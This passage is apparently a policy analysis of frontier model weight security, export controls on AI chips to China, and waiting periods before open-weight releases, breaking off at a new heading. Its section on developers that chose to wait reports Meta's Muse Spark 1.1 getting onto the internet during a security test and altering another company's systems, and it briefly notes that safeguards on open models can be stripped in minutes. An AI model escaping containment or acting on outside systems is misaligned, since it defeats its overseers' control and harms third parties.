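Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commit the companies to stronger security as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic grades its protections by "AI Safety Levels", a separate scale from RAND's despite the similar numbering. It first applied the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

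Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that exploit software flaws nobody else knows about, according to a summary of the company's August 2026 risk report on ai.rud.is. Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers. RAND's SL3 does include insiders, so ASL-3 may fall slightly short of it.

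The Financial Times reported on 4 December that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "at or just below" RAND's level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The rating came from two unnamed people, Reuters could not verify it, and neither company immediately replied to Reuters. Still, it matches what Anthropic had already written about itself. The two companies lack sufficient protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks at that level, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026).

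Outsiders can't check much of this. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that the laboratories' safety frameworks are voluntary and that nobody outside a company can verify whether it has implemented its framework. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on access to weights, but the public version omits the caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The omission is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it means that only an auditor with access to the full version could judge how strong the controls are.

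Anthropic has also disclosed a breach that shows its security depends on other companies. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic says it contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed any weights.

### What protection involves, and what it costs

The simplest protection is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought access would have to be limited to people numbering in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND suggests that researchers use models through a restricted interface that makes the weights hard to copy. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights.

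A second protection limits how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. This works because the weights are much larger than the model's answers. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the system can send out at most *B* bytes a second, copying them takes at least *S*/*B* seconds. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice the theft. The same limit would allow roughly 250,000 tokens of ordinary English text a second, since a token is about four bytes.

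RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought a company could impose them without much disruption to legitimate users, and others expected severe harm. The problem is easiest to see when developers train one model across several data centres, because they must keep sending very large updates between them. A strict limit would block those transfers as well as theft.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) accept this cost in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though contributors don't necessarily endorse the draft. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It plans for attackers equivalent to 1,000 people with up to $1 billion, working for years with skills well ahead of anything publicly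 known.

The draft would require each system that holds a protected model's weights to be inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connection. Any transfer above the limit would have to be made on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this might make training across distant sites infeasible. Code would also have to be tested and signed before running alongside the weights, which would slow down quick experiments.

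Protected hardware is a third kind of defence. Chips can keep weights encrypted except inside the processor, and can block unapproved code. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips don't fully meet their requirements. Because new security features take years to develop, laboratories would have to ask chipmakers for them now. In 2024, MIRI mentioned the related idea of making a model run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked copy would be useless elsewhere. Research on this was then at an early stage.

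Checks on staff may be the hardest measure for a private company to carry out. The SL5 draft would sort employees into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher tier, and would bar anyone from working alone in the most sensitive areas. It leaves open whether a company can vet people well enough without the government's help.

Nobody has reliably estimated how much these security measures would slow research. RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates, and they disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Slower research at closed laboratories could shorten the delay as well as reduce their profits. If strict security held up a closed laboratory's next model by two months while a follower doing its own research kept the same pace, the follower would be two months less behind. A follower that relies on distillation would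 gain less, because it would also have to wait for the new model.

### Leaks create open models, and theft usually doesn't

A leak here means that someone makes weights public without the developer's consent. A thief may instead keep the weights secret.

RAND counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to weights belonging to the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. Both leaks seem to have started with people the developer had given a copy to, so better defences against hackers would probably not have prevented either.

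The LLaMA leak let people download a model of LLaMA's ability at most about four months earlier than they otherwise would have, because Meta published the stronger Llama 2 in July 2023. Meta has since committed to restricting its unreleased frontier weights to staff who need them for their jobs, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A leak from one of today's closed laboratories could matter more, because these laboratories don't plan to publish their best models.

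A government that steals a frontier model has little reason to publish it, because publication would reveal the theft and give the model to the government's rivals. If the government keeps its copy secret, the theft gives the public no new capabilities.

A state's theft could still shorten the delay in two ways. First, the state could let one of its own laboratories train a new model on the stolen model's answers, with no account limits and all of its reasoning visible. The laboratory could then publish the new model's weights, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from ordinary distillation. The main American accusations of 2026 concern answers obtained through false accounts rather than stolen weights, so there is no public sign that this has happened. Second, the stolen model could leak by accident. RAND notes that American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, and a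 foreign agency holding a stolen model could suffer one too.

The attackers most likely to publish stolen weights are therefore hacktivists, disgruntled employees and perhaps criminals, and SL3 is meant to stop them. SL4 and SL5 add protection against states, which are the least likely to publish. Getting every frontier laboratory firmly to SL3 therefore probably does more to limit what the public can download than getting one of them to SL5. There is much more reason to pay for the higher levels if the main concern is China.

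Better security protects the current delay but does not lengthen it. It has to hold only until anyone can download an equally good model, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weights after that.

Anthropic's August report says that other measures, namely checking customers more carefully and blocking distillation, make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. The report also says the number of places an attacker could target is likely to grow as new data centres come online, some of them less secure than others. MIRI had advised keeping weights in fewer places so that each could have stronger protection.

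### Requiring security or paying for it

A laboratory whose weights are stolen loses revenue, but other people would suffer any attacks that the stolen model made possible, so a company deciding on its own will probably spend too little on security. This is the main argument for government involvement.

Governments could require a minimum level of security. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, though it doesn't specify which of RAND's attacker categories they must defend against. A stricter law could set a security level for each capability threshold and require audits. It would need to apply before training ends, because a model is worth stealing as soon as it exists. MIRI pointed out that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so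 a laboratory might discover that it needed SL4 only once it had the weights.

Another approach is to require disclosure. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that federal law require developers to publish a safety framework and, at least every six months, a report on the risks of their models. That would give governments and the public a record to work from, but a company with weak security could still comply by admitting it.

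Governments could also provide some of the security. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that laboratories may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to vet staff properly. Classified contracts would probably bring public money, but they could also shut out foreign researchers, who usually can't get American security clearances.

One objection to a mandate is that it favours large firms. An isolated, guarded facility costs much the same whether the company using it earns $50 million a year or $50 billion, so a start-up would pay a far larger share of its income. Large laboratories might welcome a rule that their smaller competitors couldn't afford. Public funding would reduce this problem only if smaller firms could get it, and governments tend to give classified work to companies they already know.

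A narrow rule would avoid much of the unfairness. RAND argues that once a model is public there is no value in securing particular copies of it, and the same reasoning applies to a closed model that is no better than one anyone can download. A mandate that covered only models with dangerous abilities beyond those of the best open-weight models would exempt most small developers, and would stop applying to each model once open models caught up. A small company that reached the frontier would still face the full cost. An open-weight developer with such a model would too, because it would have to guard the weights until it published them.

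## Export controls on chips and computing power

A laboratory that has collected a closed model's answers, or even stolen its weights, still needs advanced chips to train its own models. Export controls are meant to keep those chips scarce in China. The scarcity could lengthen the delay because Chinese laboratories publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the experiments before it use many more. Answering customers' requests also takes chips, so a laboratory that is short of them has to choose between serving users and building its next model.

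A simple model shows how much a shortage might lengthen catch-up time. Suppose the leader has *R* times the follower's computing power, the follower's supply doubles every *g* months, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every *h* months. The follower then reaches the leader's present ability after *t* months, where

*t* = log₂ *R* ÷ (1/*g* + 1/*h*)

*China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If *h* is eight months, the estimate MIRI cited, and the follower's supply doubles every year, *t* is about 19 months. Halving the follower's chips once would add just under five months. Stopping its supply from growing would instead raise the total to 32 months. The formula leaves out anything the follower learns from the leader, so these figures are too high for a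 laboratory that distils.

A chip shortage might also shorten the time a laboratory keeps a model's weights private. A laboratory without enough chips to serve its users has more reason to publish the weights, because other companies can then run the model on their own chips. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

### From October 2022 to the H200

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and some chipmaking equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the Washington think tank CSIS explained that the controls applied to all of China because the country passes its best commercial technology to its army, which makes it hard to restrict the army alone. The stated purpose was to hold back China's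 military, and delaying open-weight models is a side effect.

The early rules had gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* says officials underestimated how far developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Officials also relied on a limit on how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could evade by understating the speed or making it adjustable after sale. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were supposed to keep Chinese production from advancing beyond about 14 nanometres. Other companies got access to restricted chips through middlemen. The speech-recognition firm iFlytek, for example, rented Nvidia's A100 chips from cloud providers, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

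The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls from November 2023, and the Commerce Department tightened them again in December 2024. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of advanced models' weights. The government never enforced the rule.

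President Trump then loosened the controls on one class of chip, announcing in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which stayed off limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, with officials deciding each application separately. The rule caps sales of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers so that barred organisations can't use the chips remotely.

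Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use a third. On those assumptions, 150,000 such chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, close to the largest estimate for any American training run. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments. The licensing policy still seems to be in force, so sales could restart.

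Enforcement has been uneven. A Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). A congressional committee also said that Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested changes through Nvidia to the conditions the US government planned to attach to the sales. It isn't clear whether officials adopted any of the changes.

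### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese laboratories can train models on chips that they don't own and that are outside China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access through the cloud the path of least resistance for organisations that can't import chips. On 31 May 2026, the US Commerce Department said in guidance that companies headquartered in China needed licences to buy advanced chips, even for buyers located outside China (JBizNews, *U.S. Closes Loophole That Allowed Advanced AI Chips to Reach Chinese Firms*, 2026). The guidance didn't clearly stop these companies from renting chips.

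The department's interim rule on remote access, effective since 19 November, is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip power. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

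Under the same assumptions, 750 chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. A training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take about nine months, and one as large as China's biggest known runs would take more than two years. A laboratory could rent 700 chips at each of several sites, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule adds together data centres that operate as a single pool. Training one model across several sites generally requires such a pool. A laboratory could still spread smaller experiments and customer requests across sites, because they don't require one.

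The rule covers chips already installed abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre operator needs a licence if it starts using them for a Chinese company above the limit. Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Exporters must obtain records of how each data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide them, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

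One exemption covers systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those that choose videos for social media users. It may be hard to police, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model.

It's also doubtful whether the department had the power to issue the whole rule. It had long advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its controls, and it had asked Congress to change this by passing the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the act has not become law. The House passed it on 12 January, and a Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but the act will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless the Senate passes it first. The department has tried to avoid the problem by regulating the hardware and whoever holds it, but a data centre that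 lost its Chinese customers could still challenge the rule in court.

The act would let the department require licences for foreigners' remote use of controlled chips when it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would also apply to computing power rented inside the United States, which the November rule seems not to cover because no chip leaves the country.

### The chip bills in the defence package

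Congress may write some of these controls into the annual defence bill. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed the day before to include three chip bills. The final text was not yet public.

| Bill | What it would do | How it could lengthen the delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and limit Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad | Less computing power for training |
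| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or stock monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Harder smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking tools | Slower growth of China's own chip production |

Reports differ on how long the Blackwell ban would last. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the updated bill as a permanent ban. Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, instead gave Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and a chance to block them. Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so at first the ban would mostly stop him or a successor from changing course. By Eastland's description, the ban would not cover the H200, but resuming H200 sales could add far more computing power than Chinese laboratories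 can rent under the November limit.

The Chip Security Act would help most against physical smuggling, because tracking can show that a chip supposed to be in Malaysia is in Shenzhen, but not who is using it over the internet. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia has now announced that it will require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can locate the chips.

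The MATCH Act would take the longest to have an effect, because it targets the factories that would make chips in later years. The United States would first negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign toolmakers such as the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier draft would have banned these companies from maintaining restricted machines that Chinese factories already own, but the bill would now require them to get American permission first.

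Last year Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a similar chip bill removed from the defence package. Congress has passed the package every year for half a century, so the three bills have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in it.

### Signs that chips hold Chinese laboratories back

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest American one. Chinese developers also complain of shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. On releasing its V3.2 model in December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. That admission is better evidence than Liang's remark,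 since a developer has little reason to advertise a weakness in its own product.

Chinese laboratories also have less money. 80,000 Hours says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that large American technology firms would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for the main Chinese ones. If a dollar bought the same computing power in both countries, this roughly 7.5-fold spending gap would explain about half of the 16-fold gap in computing power. The other half would account for about five months in the formula above, and chip controls might explain it.

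That estimate is crude. It compares one year's spending with computing power built up over several years, and the controls may reduce Chinese spending by leaving less worth buying. But it suggests that lifting the controls alone would not close the gap in computing power.

### Why open models trail by only a few months

With a 25-fold gap in training compute and the same assumptions as before, the formula gives a lag of about 22 months, but the measured delay is about four to eight months.

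Part of the difference may come from the assumption about efficiency. If better methods halved the needed computing power every four months instead of every eight, the predicted lag would fall to about 14 months. Chinese developers have claimed large savings. Moonshot reportedly spent only $4.6 million training a model it released in November 2025 (Semafor, *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China's AI capabilities*, 2025). Figures like this usually leave out the experiments and failed runs before the final one, so they understate what it would cost a laboratory to start from nothing.

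A follower also avoids many of those failed runs. Once other laboratories see that an approach works in a closed model, they can concentrate on it, even if the leader publishes few details. This advantage should shrink if a follower gets so close to the frontier that it has to choose its own direction.

Distillation probably also helps Chinese developers narrow the gap. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would give the United States a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead. The remaining lead is close to the six and a half months by which 80,000 Hours says Chinese models trail. But the estimate may overstate distillation's effect, because it attributes none of the difference to rented chips or better engineering.

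Chinese laboratories may also have more computing power than official sales suggest. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Since 2024, American authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, on suspicion of smuggling some of them to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in November. If smuggling and renting chips have been common, the short delay is weak evidence of what well-enforced controls would achieve.

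The controls also take time to have an effect. Chips remain useful for several years, so a Chinese laboratory can keep training models on those it bought before a rule changed. American companies install newer chips, and their advantage grows as the Chinese stock ages. The delays measured so far date from a period when the rules had large gaps and Chinese firms could rent computing power abroad with few restrictions.

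The short delay therefore makes it unlikely that chip controls have added a year or more, but it doesn't show that they have failed. An added delay of a few months seems plausible. The November rule should provide a better test. By Kyle Chan's reasoning, if flagship models came out late in 2027 while the smaller releases between them stayed on schedule, chips would be the more likely cause.

### What the controls cost

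The main long-term risk is that the controls help China build its own chip industry. Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50 to 75% of their capital budgets on foreign chips, according to Goldman Sachs figures that Semafor reported in November 2025, and that money was beginning to move to domestic producers. Goldman expected the top firms to spend more than $70 billion in 2026, so Chinese chipmakers could eventually gain $35 billion or more a year in orders. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 controls as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side while China tried to replace American technology.

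This is the usual argument for selling China some chips, as the H200 policy does. It is weaker than it looks, because China would probably pursue its own production anyway, and the chips it bought in the meantime would help its laboratories immediately. Selling older chips makes more sense if the goal is to influence where China's chip industry will be in ten years than if the goal is a longer delay now.

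The controls also reduce sales for American and allied companies. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and the MATCH Act would put some of that at risk.

Scarcity may also have encouraged Chinese laboratories to rely on mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model processes each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token, which greatly reduces the computation for each answer. American developers use the design too, so the controls can't be the only reason for it. But if the controls have pushed Chinese laboratories to find and publish more efficient methods, some of the delay from the controls will disappear as followers adopt those methods.

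Allies and trading partners bear some of the burden. The November rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempted American-owned customers, so local companies must wait for licences that their American competitors don't need. According to Holland & Knight, chip designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" under the rule's manufacturing provisions and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. These measures could persuade governments to cooperate or give them a reason to buy chips elsewhere. Malaysia may be cooperating by requiring its data centres to disclose their chip imports.

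Toner found no agreed goal, and without one it's also hard to say how much of this is worth accepting. Zilan Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington told her stricter controls would let the United States slow its own AI development safely. When she asked how far ahead the country would need to be, nobody had a clear answer.

### Open developers outside China

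Chip controls don't restrict Amazon, Thinking Machines or Mistral, which can buy as many advanced chips as they can afford. If there had been no Chinese open-weight models on 3 December, the delay would have been 177 days, the lag of Amazon's Ergo, instead of 93. The controls could therefore have added at most 84 days, and that maximum would shrink if American or European open models improved.

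## Waiting periods before weights are published

A waiting period could delay the publication of a model that a laboratory has already trained, which chip controls can't do. It could cover American and European developers as well as Chinese ones, and it would also delay releases by developers who had copied nothing from others.

### What starts the wait

Training compute is the easiest trigger to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But compute is a poor guide to ability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, GPT-5 was well above that threshold and Kimi K2.5 was below it, although the two scored within two points of each other. A waiting period triggered at that threshold would then have let Moonshot publish K2.5 immediately.

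Counting a model's weights works no better. *Recommendations*, part of NTIA's 2024 report on open weights, notes that Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks with about a ninth as many weights. The smaller model fell outside the official definition of a risky model, which required at least tens of billions of weights. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions.

Test results measure ability more directly. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Keeping the benchmark secret makes it hard to train for, but it also means a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies. A hacking test would also miss a model that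 was dangerous only in biology.

A closed model's known abilities could also start the wait. NTIA treated them as an early sign of what open models would soon do, and wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", its name for the delay between the two. Once a closed model showed a dangerous ability, a rule could bar anyone from publishing weights that match it for a set number of months. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 showed that it could build complete software attacks, so an eight-month rule would have held back its weights for roughly three more months. Because the wait starts when the closed model appears, this trigger sets a minimum for the delay. It wouldn't help with an ability that appeared first in an open-weight model.

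### How long it lasts and how it ends

Faster releases have made a waiting period of any given length more burdensome. The trade magazine R&D World (2026) cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 90-day wait has therefore grown from about half a release cycle to nearly two. A developer that had to wait that long might have its next model ready before it could publish the last one.

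A waiting period can end on a set date or depend on evidence about the model. OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches in their June 2026 proposals, which cover frontier models generally. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares the two. OpenAI would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release, but CAISI couldn't block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic wants something closer to aircraft certification, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

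The choice matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because withdrawing a model does little once people have downloaded its weights. That is a reason to give evaluators longer with open-weight models, or to forbid publication until they have finished. But forbidding publication until then would let an understaffed agency hold a model back indefinitely without making a decision. Khan points out that OpenAI's requirement would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every frontier release.

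A waiting period that ends on evidence also requires a way to produce that evidence. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that OpenAI's proposal does not define "severe risk". Özcan and colleagues, whose tiers depend on demonstrated safety, want government AI safety institutes to write the thresholds and test methods. They point to the UK institute's "safety cases", in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports each with evidence. This approach would work best for dangers that are easy to test, such as hacking.

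### Who decides, and what happens meanwhile

When each developer decides for itself, the results are inconsistent. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic, which warned in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, with DeepSeek, which published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic wouldn't have published its weights anyway and general benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help make such weapons. Still, one cautious developer achieves little if another publishes a similar model.

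Officials can be inconsistent too, especially without a procedure. In spring 2026 the White House told Anthropic not to give more companies access to Mythos, and Anthropic complied. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the government had the legal power to require this. He also couldn't tell whether officials were worried about security or wanted to punish the European Union, which had been pressing Anthropic to include European companies.

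Mythos also provides the best evidence of what defenders can do with a head start. R&D World reports that Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, which protects websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. About 50 partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Defenders must still patch the flaws they find, and the June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

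Defenders who already have a stronger closed model learn little from early access to an open-weight one. For them, a waiting period mainly provides time to install patches, which they may not use well. If the open-weight model is as good as the best closed models, defenders who can't get those closed models need access to it during the wait, which the developer can provide by hosting it.

### Developers that have chosen to wait

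OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early example. In February OpenAI announced the model, which could write passable paragraphs of English, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full version for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. During the delay it worked with outside researchers and built a detector for machine-written text, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists had already published their own replication of the full-size model in August, so OpenAI's last few months of waiting probably held back very little.

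OpenAI waited again in July 2025, when Sam Altman postponed the release of gpt-oss a few days before it was due. He said the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He gave no new date. Aidan Clark, who led the research, said "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI couldn't retire it later as it does its hosted models. The weights came out on 5 August, about three weeks late. Özcan and colleagues thought the decision might set a precedent for testing open-weight models before release, but noted that OpenAI was applying its own framework with no outside oversight.

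Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a shorter wait of 11 days between its launch and 27 July 2026, the date set for releasing its weights. The British and American testing bodies published their preliminary assessment in that time, so outsiders could warn people about the model before anyone could download it. But Moonshot had already announced the release date. The main extra danger of open weights is what a model could do after someone trains it further, and testers using a hosted model can't find that out.

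Sometimes a problem becomes public only after a model has been in use for weeks. Meta began selling access to its closed Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026. On 5 August it disclosed that the model had got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Meta was then planning to publish the weights of the next version. If it had published the weights of version 1.1 on 9 July, people would have been running their own copies for almost four weeks before they learned of the incident. Thinking Machines proposes a staged release that would help here. According to SmarterX, an AI training company, it would start with a hosted model that the company monitors and end with full publication, with each step depending on evidence from the one before.

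### Waiting for safety and waiting for revenue

A developer has a reason to wait even if it thinks its model is harmless. Until it publishes the weights, it is the only company that can sell access to the model. After that, any company with enough chips can host the same model, and competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running it. As open-weight developers start to need income, one would therefore expect their reasons for waiting to shift from safety toward commerce, as RedMonk found.

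A wait for safety can look the same from outside as a commercial one. If the wait is for safety, bad test results should be able to change the decision, and the developer should be able to describe the tests. OpenAI's 2025 delay fits this fairly well, because Altman set no date and OpenAI wasn't selling the model in the meantime. Kimi K3's wait looks more commercial, because Moonshot was selling access and had set the date in advance. Moonshot also got credit for openness early. On 23 July, four days before K3's weights were due, *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) described them as publicly available.

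A delay gives defenders the same number of days whatever the developer's reason for waiting. But a commercial delay isn't longer for more dangerous models, and a developer may shorten it when a competitor publishes something similar. Governments therefore can't rely on commercial delays for extra time when it matters most.

### From monitoring to a voluntary review

Venzke (2024), in *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, explains that NTIA wrote its 2024 report because an executive order from President Biden asked it to study whether public weights could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting weights or to rule out future restrictions. It argued that a ban would cut off the research needed to settle the question.

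It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a model crossed one. Each risk would have its own warning signs and a list of possible responses. The strongest responses included requiring a licence before release, allowing the public to use only a hosted version, and ordering distribution platforms to keep certain weights off their sites.

This amounts to a waiting period that officials would impose only if needed. They would have to act before a dangerous ability reached open weights, since NTIA thought the ability might be impossible to remove afterwards. With a delay of four to eight months, Congress would probably have to grant the powers beforehand. NTIA admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

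His own order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Several news reports described this as 30 days before public release, but public release could come months after the release to partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order doesn't mention open weights, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for publishing one.

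MacCarthy calls the review "voluntary in name only" because the government can threaten export controls against companies that don't cooperate. The Commerce Department used that power against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos ten days after Trump signed the order, so the threat is credible.

### Whether the review covers open models

The administration finished designing the review in early August and discussed it with companies at the White House on 4 August. It published no details, and press accounts of how the review would treat open models differ. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described an exemption for cheaper open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the exemption covered open-weight models made by American companies. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared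 US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) reported that officials told American companies their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (The Standard) cited Axios as reporting that the review applies only to closed models.

The last version would explain the other three, except that "lower-cost" might allow a review of an expensive open model. Outsiders could not check this because the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

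Reviewing only closed models could shorten the delay. Suppose a closed model would have come out on 1 March and a follower doing its own research publishes equally good weights on 1 July, four months later. If the closed developer waits 30 days for the review, the delay falls to about three months, and its partners have a month less to prepare. A follower that relies on distillation would have to wait too, so its delay would stay much the same. Government agencies would still have had the model during the review.

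National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. MacCarthy thinks lobbying also helped. Nvidia and a new trade body, the Little Tech Association, had campaigned against a possible ban on Chinese open models. He thinks they were right to oppose the ban, but that this didn't justify exempting open models from safety checks. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that reviewing only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

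Users can remove an open model's safeguards in minutes, so some people think reviewing those safeguards is pointless. But evaluators can remove the safeguards themselves and test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The result would show whether the model was safe to publish at all. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, for instance by distilling it. That reply is weak because distillation takes much more work and the provider can interfere. In June, R&D World could still write that cheap open-weight models fell below the order's threshold, but that is harder to assume after GLM-5.3.

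### What Congress has in front of it

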